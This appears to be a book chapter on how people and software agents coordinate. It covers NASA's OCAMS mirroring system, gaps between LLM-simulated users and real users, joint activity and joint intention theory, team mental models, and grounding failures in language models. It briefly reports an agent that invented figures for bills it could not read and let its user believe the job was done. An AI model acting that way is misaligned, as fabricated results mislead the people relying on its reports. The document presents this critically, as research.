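The fullest test of the method took place in Mission Control in Houston. A flight controller there, called the OCA officer, moved all files between the ground and the space station, including schedules, procedures, photographs, crew email, medical data and newspapers. The position was named after the communications adapter that linked the computers. *NASA's OCA Mirroring System*, by Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues, describes how NASA automated one part of the job, known as mirroring.

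Mirroring meant repeating each relevant change to the station's files on a ground-based copy of its computer network. Flight controllers could then investigate a problem on the copy without disturbing the crew's computers. The networks had different security levels and were not connected, so officers carried files between them on a USB stick.

Ethnographers and computer scientists worked with the officers for six months to study and simulate the officers' work. They ran the simulation on the real file traffic for November 2006, which was 3,843 files. The simulated officers spent more time writing the log for the next shift and verifying that the ground computers had processed the files correctly than they spent copying files, so a tool that only copied files faster would have left most of the work in place.

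Over the next three months the team designed a set of software agents to do the mirroring and logging, and simulated a future officer working with them on the same month of files. Although the future officer had the new task of checking the software for errors, the simulated time spent on mirroring fell from 6.7% of a shift to 0.4%, or from about 32 minutes to two in an eight-hour shift.

The officers reviewed both simulations by looking through timelines of what their simulated counterparts did. The modellers also confirmed that every file reached the right place in the simulation of current work. These checks are reasonable for testing whether the model had the right activities in the right order, but weaker for testing how long each activity took.

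Three developers then turned the simulated agents into working software in a month. It took six months to persuade Mission Control's engineering boards to let the software connect the three networks. NASA put the system, called OCAMS, into round-the-clock service on 8 July 2008.

From late June to 1 December, OCAMS processed 128,311 files and mirrored 19,711 of them. About 14% of the mirrored files had an issue that an officer had to handle, which is roughly 17 files a day, or about six per shift.

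Sierhuis and colleagues used the 14% to estimate how much time the system really saved. They took the 0.4% of a shift that the simulation had predicted and added the time for handling 14% of the files by hand. For the manual work they used a rounded figure of 6% of a shift:

0.4 + 0.14 × 6 = 1.24% of a shift

That is a saving of 79% relative to 6%; the predicted saving was 93%. With the unrounded 6.7%, the savings are 80% and 94%.

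The estimate assumes that the simulated times were right, and that a file with an issue takes as long as an ordinary file did before automation. An officer could sometimes just correct a setting and run the file again, which might be quicker. On the other hand, someone who has not been following the process may need longer to work out what went wrong. The result depends heavily on this, as the same sum shows with other values:

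| Time for a file with an issue, compared with mirroring one by hand | Share of shift | Minutes in eight hours | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No files with issues (the prediction) | 0.40% | 2 | 93% |
| The same | 1.24% | 6 | 79% |
| Twice as long | 2.08% | 10 | 65% |
| Four times as long | 3.76% | 18 | 37% |

The system would stop saving time only if a troublesome file took nearly seven times as long as manual mirroring. So it very probably did save time, but the calculated figure of 79% still depends on the simulation. Timing the officers for a few weeks after July 2008 would have given a better figure.

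### Design choices that came from practice

Several features of OCAMS came from what the team learned about the job. The software proposed whether to mirror each file, and the officer could accept the proposal or change it to "mirror", "don't mirror" or "mirror manually". Clancey, Sierhuis and Seah list the officer's ability to override the software among the design constraints, because the officer kept responsibility for the result.

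OCAMS also automatically wrote much of the handover log, including entries for its own errors. Writing the log had been one of the two most time-consuming tasks in the simulation. The next officer could now see what both the software and the previous officer had done.

The officers insisted on being able to go back to mirroring by hand at any time, partly because new officers had to learn the job without OCAMS. An engineer thinking only about breakdowns might have provided a manual mode without expecting people to practise with it.

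The rules for handling files were surprisingly irregular. The 2008 paper looks for principles behind how 31 types of file were handled, such as mirroring operational files but leaving medical and personal ones alone. Three simple categories covered 12 of the types, but the other 19 needed eight more categories, many of them exceptions. The officers' manual gave a procedure for each type, and in this case those procedures were a better guide than a neat theory of the work would have been.

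Rules like these change, and at first only the developers could update them in the software. A release in March 2009 added a prototype editor that let officers revise the rules themselves. Hall, Clancey and colleagues say in *ISS Operations Cost Reductions through Automation of Real-Time Planning Tasks* that without the editor, the system would have been so inflexible that it would probably have become unusable.

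Telling people that their files had moved was harder to automate completely. The officers notified people by email, phone, the voice network, or an online tracking system, or by calling out across the room. A release in September 2009 automated the emails and the updates to the tracking system. Colleagues can overhear a remark made across the room, as they did in the London Underground control room, but they can't overhear an email.

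By then OCAMS was doing 80–90% of the officers' tasks on the ground, according to Hall and colleagues. All the officers had adopted it within a few weeks of the first release, although they could still work by hand.

### Whose interests the observation served

In 2007 the managers of mission operations asked each division to cut operating costs by 30% by 2012, and OCAMS was part of the response. The 2008 paper describes the aim as a 30% cut in personnel costs. In the summer of 2011 the fourth release of OCAMS began sending and retrieving files automatically once the flight director and other controllers had approved a request. Hall and colleagues wrote that this would let the planning branch eliminate the OCA officer's console position in 2012. Other planners, or OCA staff working in an office, would take on the remaining administrative work.

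Because someone had to fill the position day and night, removing it would save several full-time salaries. Hall and colleagues put the savings from OCAMS and two other automation projects at $8–10 million through 2020.

Clancey, Sierhuis and Seah advise designers to work with the people who will use a tool, "not just the people who are being replaced (if any)". At Mission Control the two groups were largely the same. The officers supplied the data, let researchers watch them, corrected the simulations and explained the exceptions. Their help rid them of a task they found cumbersome and annoying, and they told the researchers that they liked the system very much, but it also made it possible, in the longer run, to run the console without them.

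The project wasn't a trick, since the 2008 paper states the staffing aim openly. Only about ten of the 38 controllers certified for the position worked at the console regularly, and most of the others did so once or twice a month, so ending the position would not have eliminated 38 jobs. NASA also had a fair case that carrying files around on a USB stick was a poor use of a flight controller's time.

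The officers could decide how the software treated a photograph or what went into the log, but management set the staffing target. The NASA team drew on participatory design, a tradition of involving workers that owes much to Scandinavian projects of the 1970s. In those projects, trade unions sought a say over whether and how employers introduced computers, which is much more power than officers get from being consulted about a tool.

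Detailed observations help designers, but they also help anyone who wants to remove the job. If researchers record the informal help and workarounds, software can take over more of the work with less disruption. Anonymity, which Qadri and colleagues offered their participants, gives little protection when the study is about a single position. Researchers should at least tell people before the first visit what management hopes to do with the results, so that they can decide how much to show, even though some will show less and the model will be less accurate as a result.

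### Simulated users built from language models

Developers of language-model agents rarely build anything like a Brahms model. More often, they have one language model play the user and talk to another that acts as the agent. They give the simulated user a short description of a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone.

Users simulated by a language model can converse, which fills one of the biggest gaps in Brahms, whose simulated people exchanged beliefs without words. But the NASA team wrote its Brahms rules after months of watching particular officers. A user simulated by a language model behaves mostly according to the model's training, so it may be fluent and plausible without resembling the people who will use the agent.

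Researchers have tested how closely simulated people resemble real ones on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer, and software scores each conversation by checking whether the database ends up in the correct state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared these people with 31 simulators.

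Each simulator's score out of 100 is the average of six measures. Four cover the customer's behaviour: style, and how the customer gives information, asks for clarification and reacts to errors. The other two are whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as it does with people, and whether the simulator rates the service as people do. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

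The simulated customers were too polite and too similar to one another. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else, whereas people would push back. Zhou and colleagues say this creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-5, and four models trained to imitate people did worse than most general-purpose models.

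The human customers were paid volunteers acting out a script, with no real flights at stake. People who could lose their own money may be even less patient, in which case the true gap is wider than the study found.

Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is, so a developer cannot treat the score as an upper limit. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks that ranged from ones where the agent always failed with a simulated user to ones where it always succeeded. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

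Part of the first difference is probably chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs each, and the agent would have done better on another try at some of the tasks it failed all five times, whether a person or a simulation played the customer. The errors partly cancelled out, so the overall averages were fairly close, at 45.2% with the Americans and 50% in simulation. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss the errors.

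The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all the shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with one model and 75.9% with another. Developers could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

Simulated users represented some people worse than others. Among the Americans, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often for the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%). Among younger participants in the four countries studied, simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and people in India equally poorly. A team that tested only with simulated customers could release an agent that works noticeably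 worse for some users without seeing this in its test results.

The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap. Simulators that behaved differently were closer to real users when combined than each was alone. This makes sense if much of the gap arises because each simulator simulates roughly the same person every time.

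Better instructions may not make simulated users much more realistic. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real ones wrote 12.8. The researchers tried telling the model to be brief and showing it real messages to imitate. After each change, a program trained to tell real sessions from simulated ones still scored at least 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, closed the gap. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) instead based its simulated shoppers on a study of real ones.

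For now, simulated users seem best suited to finding obvious faults with little effort before real people try the agent. If the agent loses an order while talking to a patient customer who supplies every detail, it clearly needs fixing, and no field study is needed to show that. But these tests usually involve one user and one agent in a single conversation, with no colleagues, no next shift and no phone calls interrupting. A language model could play the OCA officer, but it would spend time on the handover log only if somebody had already noticed that officers do.

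## What research on human teams says coordination requires

As well as moving files, OCA officers in Mission Control kept a handover log so that the next officer wouldn't have to guess what still needed doing. Most teams put effort into keeping their members informed in this way. Researchers have tried to explain in general terms what that effort achieves, so that designers don't have to rediscover it in every workplace.

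*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), which Bradshaw and Woods co-authored, contains the account that matters most for Bradshaw's proposal. The group drew on the psychologist Herbert Clark's study of conversation. Even a casual chat takes a good deal of coordination, because each person has to follow what the other is saying, prepare a reply and judge when to speak. The group extended Clark's ideas to relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football teams. They warned that conversation is an imperfect model for teamwork, since it usually has no leader or plan and doesn't involve physical tasks such as passing a baton at full speed.

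### Joint activity and the Basic Compact

On this account, an activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and then combine the halves are working in parallel, but their work becomes a joint activity if each keeps revising in response to the other's half.

Joint activity has three requirements. The parties must be able to predict each other's actions reasonably well. They need enough common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and keep repairing as they work. They must also be able to redirect each other when conditions change.

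All this takes effort, so the parties also need what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, an agreement to support the coordination. People rarely state it. They accept that they may have to put aside some of their own short-term aims. They also try to notice and correct misunderstandings, acknowledge each other's signals, and tell the others before they drop out. Even two people having a furious argument keep to such a compact for as long as they want the argument to continue.

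The group's main illustration is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going in the same direction, so Bob will follow her until he recognises the streets. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone, stop at lights that are changing, and avoid clever shortcuts. Bob has to keep her in sight and let her know when he no longer needs her.

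Suppose Alice and Bob never speak, and a friend tells Alice that Bob will be driving behind her. Bob isn't sure she agreed to lead him. When she turns down several side streets, he decides she is lost and goes off on his own, so Alice circles back to look for him. Or Bob takes a wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he now knows the way and drives home. Neither has behaved badly, but each had to guess what the other's driving meant because they had never confirmed the arrangement with each other.

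Researchers disagree about how widely the idea of a compact applies. In *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque, who devised the convoy example, say that ordinary traffic involves no teamwork, although drivers coordinate through signs and rules. Klein and colleagues think that drivers do have a compact to follow the rules of the road, and that a driver rushing someone to hospital can signal a temporary exit from it by switching on the hazard lights. The difference has some practical importance for a hospital delivery robot. When the robot passes visitors in the corridor, it is much like a driver in ordinary traffic and may need only to follow conventions they recognise. If it is bringing a drug that a nurse is waiting for, the situation is closer to a convoy, and the nurse needs to know if the robot isn't coming.

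### Common ground and how teams lose it

Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground into three parts: what the parties knew before they started, what has happened since, and the current state of the work. A short exchange between two anaesthesiologists shows all three. During surgery for a weak spot in a patient's brain artery, the senior anaesthesiologist left in a quiet period to check on another case. The patient's heart rate then dropped. The resident treated it and paged his senior colleague, but the treatment made the heart beat too fast.

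The senior doctor came back in, glanced at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic" (the heart was beating fast). The resident answered, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic" (beating too slowly).

Both doctors knew that a slow heart was the greater danger in this operation, and both could see the current reading, but the senior doctor had missed the events that led to it. His remark showed the resident how he understood the situation and invited an explanation. The resident replied that the fast heartbeat had followed a slow one, so they could start looking for the cause of the original drop. A designer with only a transcript would probably mistake the exchange for small talk.

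This kind of repair depends on somebody noticing the gap, and nobody notices it in the failure that Klein and colleagues regard as fundamental. One person assumes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know it, or even that it exists, so they never ask. The first person takes the lack of questions as a sign that all is well.

In their example, Gary Klein had given a talk in Scotland that a colleague, Dave, was to repeat in Vienna. Klein asked his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation, and she did. The day before the flight, Klein found Dave anxiously trying to fill large gaps. Veronica had taken "the presentation" to mean the slide file, while Klein had also meant the handouts for an exercise.

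Clark's "joint action ladder" shows what went wrong. The recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it and act on it. If the recipient acts sensibly on the message, the sender can usually infer that the earlier steps happened. Inferring later steps from earlier ones is risky, because a person may open a message without reading it, or read it without understanding it. Klein knew that Dave had received a file and concluded that Dave had what he needed.

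Asking people to repeat a request back is a common remedy, but the group doubts that it would have helped much here. Veronica would have reported sending the presentation, and Klein might well have been satisfied. They think explaining the purpose would have been better, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna that Klein had run in Scotland. The same advice seems sensible for anyone delegating to a language-model agent, since an agent that knows the purpose of an instruction can use it to notice that something is missing.

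Automation can produce the same failure. In a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Woods, 18 experienced pilots programmed a landing approach that included altitude limits. Air traffic control then switched them to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the change, the flight computer deleted the limits without alerting them, even though the limits still applied. A human copilot would have kept the limits. Four pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 noticed too late to avoid breaking the limits.

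People who share a display can't always tell whether their teammates have noticed new information on it. During an army exercise, an important event appeared on the large screen at a command post. The brigade commander saw it but couldn't tell whether a particular staff officer had, so he radioed the officer to point it out.

These cases illustrate the theory persuasively, but the researchers chose them because they fit, so they don't show how often teams lose common ground or how much of it a given job needs. The researchers also hold that breakdowns are inevitable however careful people are, which would be hard to disprove. The theory has held up well as a checklist of things that can go wrong, but it gives a designer little help in deciding which of them to spend the most money on.

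### Ten challenges for agents

Later in 2004 the same researchers, joined by Robert Hoffman, turned the theory into ten challenges for anyone building an agent to work with people. Several of them bear on more than one requirement, but they fall roughly into these groups:

| Requirement | What the agent has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Basic Compact | Support the team's coordination, and warn the others if it is failing or about to stop |
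| | Help to keep down the time and effort that coordination costs everyone |
| Predictability | Act in ways that people can anticipate, and anticipate what they will do |
| | Make its state and intentions obvious |
| Common ground | Keep track of what the others are trying to do and whether they are in trouble |
| | Notice and interpret people's signals, including pauses and a sudden hurry |
| | Draw attention to what matters without burying people in messages |
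| Redirection | Let people change what it does while it works |
| | Negotiate over goals when the situation changes |
| | Plan in a way that lets others contribute and revise |

The challenges conflict. People have to spend time reading every signal that makes an agent easier to predict. An agent that adapts to a person's habits becomes harder to predict, and the person may then be reluctant to adapt to the agent. So no agent can do as well as possible on all ten challenges, and designers have to decide which matter most in a particular job. Observability and directability, which the list covers under predictability and redirection, later became separate design requirements.

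### Joint intention as a formal theory

Klein and colleagues describe the duties partners have to each other. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) had earlier tried, in *On Acting Together*, to derive some of those duties from a formal-logic definition of joint commitment.

A single agent committed to a goal, *p*, believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* has been achieved, that *p* is impossible, or that its reason for wanting *p* no longer holds.

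Replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" is not enough to extend this definition to a pair. Two people mutually believe something when each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The extended definition requires a shared goal to last until the pair mutually believe that it has been achieved, is impossible or is pointless. Suppose that Alice, driving in the convoy, realises she doesn't know where Bob lives. She has to give up the goal of leading him home, since a rational agent doesn't pursue something it believes impossible. The shared goal therefore ends while Bob is still unaware of the problem, before the two can mutually believe that the goal is impossible. So if a private discovery like Alice's can happen, the pair never had a joint commitment under this definition.

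It doesn't help to say that the commitment ends as soon as mutual belief ends, because then either driver could leave at the first moment of doubt. Levesque and colleagues' solution is to require a weaker goal of each partner, which can take three forms:

| What Alice believes about the goal | What she has to want |
| --- | --- |
| It is still open | To achieve it |
| They have achieved it | For both of them to know that |
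| It is impossible | For both of them to know that |

Two agents, *x* and *y*, are then jointly committed to *p*, for a reason *q*, under this condition:

JPG(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) = MB(not *p*) and MG(*p*) and UNTIL [MB(*p*) or MB(never *p*) or MB(not *q*)], WMG(*p*)

Here JPG stands for "joint persistent goal" and MB for mutual belief. MG means the two agents mutually believe that both want *p*, and WMG means they mutually believe that each has at least the weaker goal. Agents with a joint persistent goal agree that the job isn't done and that both want it done. Until they agree that it is done, impossible or no longer worth doing, each can count on the other to be either working on it or trying to report that it is over.

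The duty to communicate follows from this. If Bob recognises his own street, he can't just turn off, because his commitment to the drive has become a commitment to tell Alice. If one of them learns that the reason for the trip has lapsed, that person isn't released until the other knows too. And if Alice loses sight of Bob for a minute, she has to go on assuming that he is following. She may waste some effort, but she can rely on Bob to tell her if she no longer needs to drive slowly. If both of them gave up whenever they had doubts, even a brief separation at a red light would end the convoy.

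Designers of software agents found the theory useful because one general rule, to tell the team when a goal is achieved or out of reach, could replace many instructions for particular faults. By the same theory, the agent in Wang and colleagues' recordings that invented figures for bills it couldn't read broke a partner's duty, because it let its user believe the job was done.

The theory makes the strong assumption that partners can always reach mutual belief. If messages can get lost, the sender needs confirmation that a message arrived, the recipient needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on, so no finite number of messages can establish mutual belief. In practice, people stop confirming when they have enough evidence for their purpose. Klein and colleagues point out that a nod is enough in friendly conversation, while people negotiating a contract check much more carefully.

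### Agreements that people keep revising

In the formal account, the goal *p* stays the same from when the partners commit to it until they drop it, but people at work often change the goal as they go. When the geologists in Utah walked around a ledge, they changed what the exploration would consist of rather than abandoning it or reporting it impossible.

Sierhuis, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Human-Agent Teamwork and Adjustable Autonomy in Practice*, criticise research on software teams for taking too simple a view of joint goals. They draw on the psychologists Dorwin Cartwright and Alvin Zander, who found that a team's difficulties depend partly on how clear its goal is and how far members agree on the means of reaching it. Sierhuis and colleagues distinguish four kinds of goal. The examples here are invented:

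| Kind of goal | Example on a space station |
| --- | --- |
| A person's goal for herself | An astronaut wants to finish in time to call her family |
| A person's goal for the team | She wants the crew to rely less on the ground |
| The team's goal | The crew wants to complete the week's experiments |
| The team's goal for a person | The crew wants her to run the centrifuge |

These goals can differ without conflicting, and people often adjust one to fit another. If the centrifuge jams, the astronaut may swap jobs with a colleague and still make her call. An agent given only the team's goal for her would record a failure and might sound an alarm.

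Klein and colleagues prefer to treat planning and carrying out a task as incremental and "forever tentative". The formal theory could instead treat each change as the end of one joint commitment and the start of another. That is logically consistent, but partners would have to reach a fresh agreement every time someone walked around a ledge. Designers can accept Klein and colleagues' view and still keep the duty to report, as long as they extend it so that an agent also tells people when it starts to interpret the goal differently, even if it still considers the goal achievable. For example, a coding agent asked to make a test pass should tell people if it decides that the test itself is wrong.

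### Shared mental models and unrequested information

Psychologists have measured something close to common ground in teams, called a shared mental model, which is the similar, organised knowledge that members hold about the task and the team. A related idea, transactive memory, describes teams whose members know different things but know who knows what. For example, a surgeon doesn't need the anaesthesiologist's knowledge of drug doses, but does need to know whom to ask.

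In *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 231 correlations from 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between a team's shared knowledge and its performance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a team in the top half for shared knowledge has about a 62% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That is a useful advantage, but about 38% of the teams in the top half for shared knowledge would still be in the bottom half for performance.

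In the original analysis, transactive memory (knowing who knows what) had a stronger relationship with performance than shared mental models (similar knowledge among members), at 0.44 compared with 0.32. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated that analysis with newer studies and found that similar knowledge was the better predictor of performance. Knowing who knows what was more closely related to how well members worked together during the work. Both analyses linked the two kinds of knowledge to performance, but their ranking looks too unstable to base an agent's design on.

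How researchers measure mental models also affects what they find. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010) found that shared models were related to performance whichever method researchers used, but only methods that captured how people organise their knowledge predicted how the team worked together. For example, two nurses may list the same ten tasks and still clash if they disagree about which has to come first. Neither the paper's 23 studies nor the larger analysis can establish what causes what. Teams that understand each other may perform better, but a run of success may also give people the time and goodwill to learn how their colleagues think.

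Experiments that train some teams and not others give better evidence on that question. The US Navy paid for several after 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In one, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, of the research company Alphatech, had naval officers play the team in a warship's combat information centre, where staff track aircraft and advise the officer in charge. They trained teams to recognise signs of stress and to change how they coordinated when the pressure rose. They reported in 1999 that the trained teams improved and did better than untrained teams.

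In *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, Sperry (1995) analyses data from the Alphatech experiment and explains the reasoning behind it. Team members who share a picture of the situation and know each other's jobs can anticipate what information a colleague will need and send it before anyone asks. This saves the time spent asking when the team is most pressed for time.

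Researchers measure this with the anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = transfers of information ÷ requests for information

If an officer asks 20 questions in an hour and gets 20 answers, the ratio is 1. If the officer asks 10 questions and receives 30 reports, the ratio is 3, because colleagues have volunteered most of the information.

Sperry found that the superior teams had better teamwork skills and more confidence in the officer in charge. The superior teams also felt they were working harder, so good coordination doesn't necessarily make a job feel easier. Under high stress, teams communicated and coordinated less well. The comparison between superior and good teams is weaker evidence than the comparison between trained and untrained teams, because a grader who has just watched a team succeed is likely to think well of its teamwork.

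A high anticipation ratio isn't always good, because the ratio counts messages whether or not they are true or useful. On the Vincennes, the officer responsible for air defence passed on reports that the approaching aircraft was descending, although the readout in front of him would have shown that it was climbing. The agent that Qadri and colleagues placed in office chats would have had a high ratio because it volunteered comments all day. To benefit from the Navy's findings, an agent would have to know what its colleagues are doing and what they already know, and sometimes conclude that they need nothing.

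### Whether an agent can be a teammate

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe people and agents as a team. William Clancey, who led much of the NASA work with Brahms, argued in 2004 that agents' goals are artificial and that true collaboration requires a consciousness capable of having a personal project, as opposed to an assigned job. He preferred to call agents assistants.

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made a more practical objection in 2007. Although Nass was well known for experiments showing that people readily treat computers as social beings, he and Groom argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. They expected people to find robots untrustworthy when it mattered and to reject them as team members. They suggested that designers instead look for arrangements in which robots complement people.

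The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers who think of a machine as a teammate end up imitating people instead of building powerful tools that people control. One of his favourite examples is the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but shows the photographer a preview and lets them decide whether to take the picture. Shneiderman also worries that calling a machine a teammate makes it easier to blame "the team" for a mistake and overlook the company that built the machine or the manager who installed it.

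Klein and colleagues conceded in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compacts people make with each other, and that future agents might at best resemble a young child on the team, literal-minded and insensitive to nuance. They kept the word "teamwork" because they thought it would lead designers to build automation that surprises people less. They also warned against copying people for its own sake, which they compared to insisting that aeroplanes flap their wings. Matthew Johnson and Alonso Vera argued in 2019 that more capable machines will need more skill at working with others, because nearly everything the machines do affects somebody else's work.

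Both sides want machines whose state people can see and whose actions people can control, so the designer's choice of word hardly matters for a camera or a spreadsheet. The tool metaphor is less helpful for an agent that works unattended for hours, such as one repairing a database overnight. People need the agent to report that it has given up, which they don't expect of a tool. The Basic Compact gives the designer a reason to build in that report, and the designer can test whether the agent sends it without deciding whether the agent has intentions or a sense of self.

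Shneiderman's point about responsibility still holds. People keep to a compact partly because they lose something if they break it, such as a colleague's trust or a job. An agent that drives off and leaves Bob behind loses nothing, so someone who can be held accountable has to be responsible for the duties it performs.

The comparison with a young child is out of date. Klein and colleagues gave the example of a traveller who wants the least confusing route, which depends on what the traveller already knows and which landmarks he or she would recognise. Navigation services in 2004 could find only the fastest or shortest route. A language model can understand the traveller's request and could easily ask which parts of the city are familiar, but it may not do so.

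### How language models establish common ground

Researchers call the work of establishing common ground "grounding". In 2024 a group led by Omar Shaikh at Stanford compared language models with people at the same points in recorded conversations. The models asked fewer questions, checked their understanding less, and mostly wrote as though common ground already existed. Training on people's preferences between answers made this worse. A plausible reason is that people comparing two replies usually pick the one that attempts the task over the one that asks a question.

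In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues then compared real conversations with OpenAI models, taken from the WildChat and Bing Chat collections, with a third collection in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled the purpose of each message, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a small sample.

| What the study counted | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
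| --- | --- | --- |
| User's messages that correct a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User's messages that clarify or ask for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's messages that clarify or ask for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant's messages that give much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-up requests for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that models were three times less likely than people to clarify, but that figure compares the models with their own users. The people who played the assistant clarified just as rarely as the models, at 2%. Those people had a narrower set of tasks, such as bookings, where there may have been less to clear up, and the researchers caution against comparing the collections directly. The first row is more informative, because it shows that users had to correct the models six times as often as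 they corrected a person. The models mostly responded to uncertainty by writing more.

Misunderstandings also came in clusters. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages showed signs of a problem, such as a correction or a reworded request. After one such message, the next had a 30% chance of showing signs of a problem too. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that early failures may cause later ones, but some requests are harder and would produce trouble at every turn.

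The researchers also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Some requests are clear enough to answer at once. For the others, the model should ask a question, because the request is too vague or the user will probably want to develop the answer further. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of the rest, about the same as a program that never asked questions.

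Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached 54% once the researchers added a second program that predicted when a question was needed and told the model to ask one. So the model could ask questions but was bad at identifying when to ask them. That is difficult to predict, and the second program did only moderately better than chance across ordinary conversations. The researchers used the same kind of program to choose the test's requests, and some of the choices are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, but many people who type that would be happy with a list of common causes.

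Developers have since replaced all the models in that test, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Some products now make clarifying the request a fixed first step. OpenAI's deep research tool, released in February 2025, typically asks the user to narrow a request before it starts a long search, and the developers interviewed about coding agents in 2026 described planning jointly with the agent before it wrote any code. A fixed first step catches misunderstandings that are visible at the start, but it misses those that arise later in the job and wastes time when the request was already clear.

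Eric Horvitz, one of Shaikh's co-authors, has long argued that a system should weigh the burden of asking against the harm of guessing wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent has misread a request, and a mistake would waste 30 minutes of its user's time. Guessing would then waste six minutes on average, so the agent should ask if the question takes one minute to answer. If the chance of a misreading is only 2%, guessing would waste 36 seconds on average, and the agent should proceed without asking.

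The agent can make that calculation only if it has some idea that it might be wrong. Veronica didn't ask Klein which files he meant because, as far as she knew, a presentation was just a slide file.

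## Mapping how people and agents depend on each other

The theory of joint activity lists many ways for coordination to fail, but a designer with a limited budget needs to know which matter in a particular job. One way to find out is to go through the job and ask what the person and the agent need from each other at each step. The roboticist Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and others turned this into a method called interdependence analysis. Interdependence here means that one party needs, or can benefit from, what another does. Johnson's group was reacting against an older approach, in which designers divide the tasks between people and machines.

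### Sharing out the tasks

The older approach dates from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It listed 11 things that either people or the machines of the time did better. In shortened form they were:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
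| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Taken literally, the Fitts list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But the 1951 report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and it also mentioned cost, training and maintaining people's skills as considerations. The warning was sensible, since computers have caught up with people on several entries in the left-hand column.

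A person and a computer can share a task, though the list suggests that each task belongs wholly to one or the other. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, and at most of them the two share the work. At the lowest level the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest, it decides and acts without regard to the person. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens applied such levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Cars have their own scale of automation, from 0 to 5. In 2025 Kevin Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed five levels for AI agents, based on whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

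Both the list and the levels have defenders. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that the list captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that machines take over what they do better than people. They point out that many of the more detailed methods cover fewer situations and have worked only in laboratories. But they defend the list as a scientific theory that explains past decisions, not as a guide to engineering decisions, so an engineer who accepts their argument may still need a design method.

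*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) makes a more practical case for levels of automation, defending their use in design with a model of the trade-off they involve. More automation tends to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people then follow less of what is going on and cope worse when the automation fails. This warning is useful to a designer choosing between broad options, but it doesn't identify what people need to follow.

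### Support within a task

In *Coactive Design* (2010), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues criticized these approaches as "autonomy-centered" because they deal with who does a task and how freely, but miss how the parties support each other while doing it. They borrowed an example from Herbert Clark, who observed that a musician goes about playing the same piece differently in a duet than in a solo.

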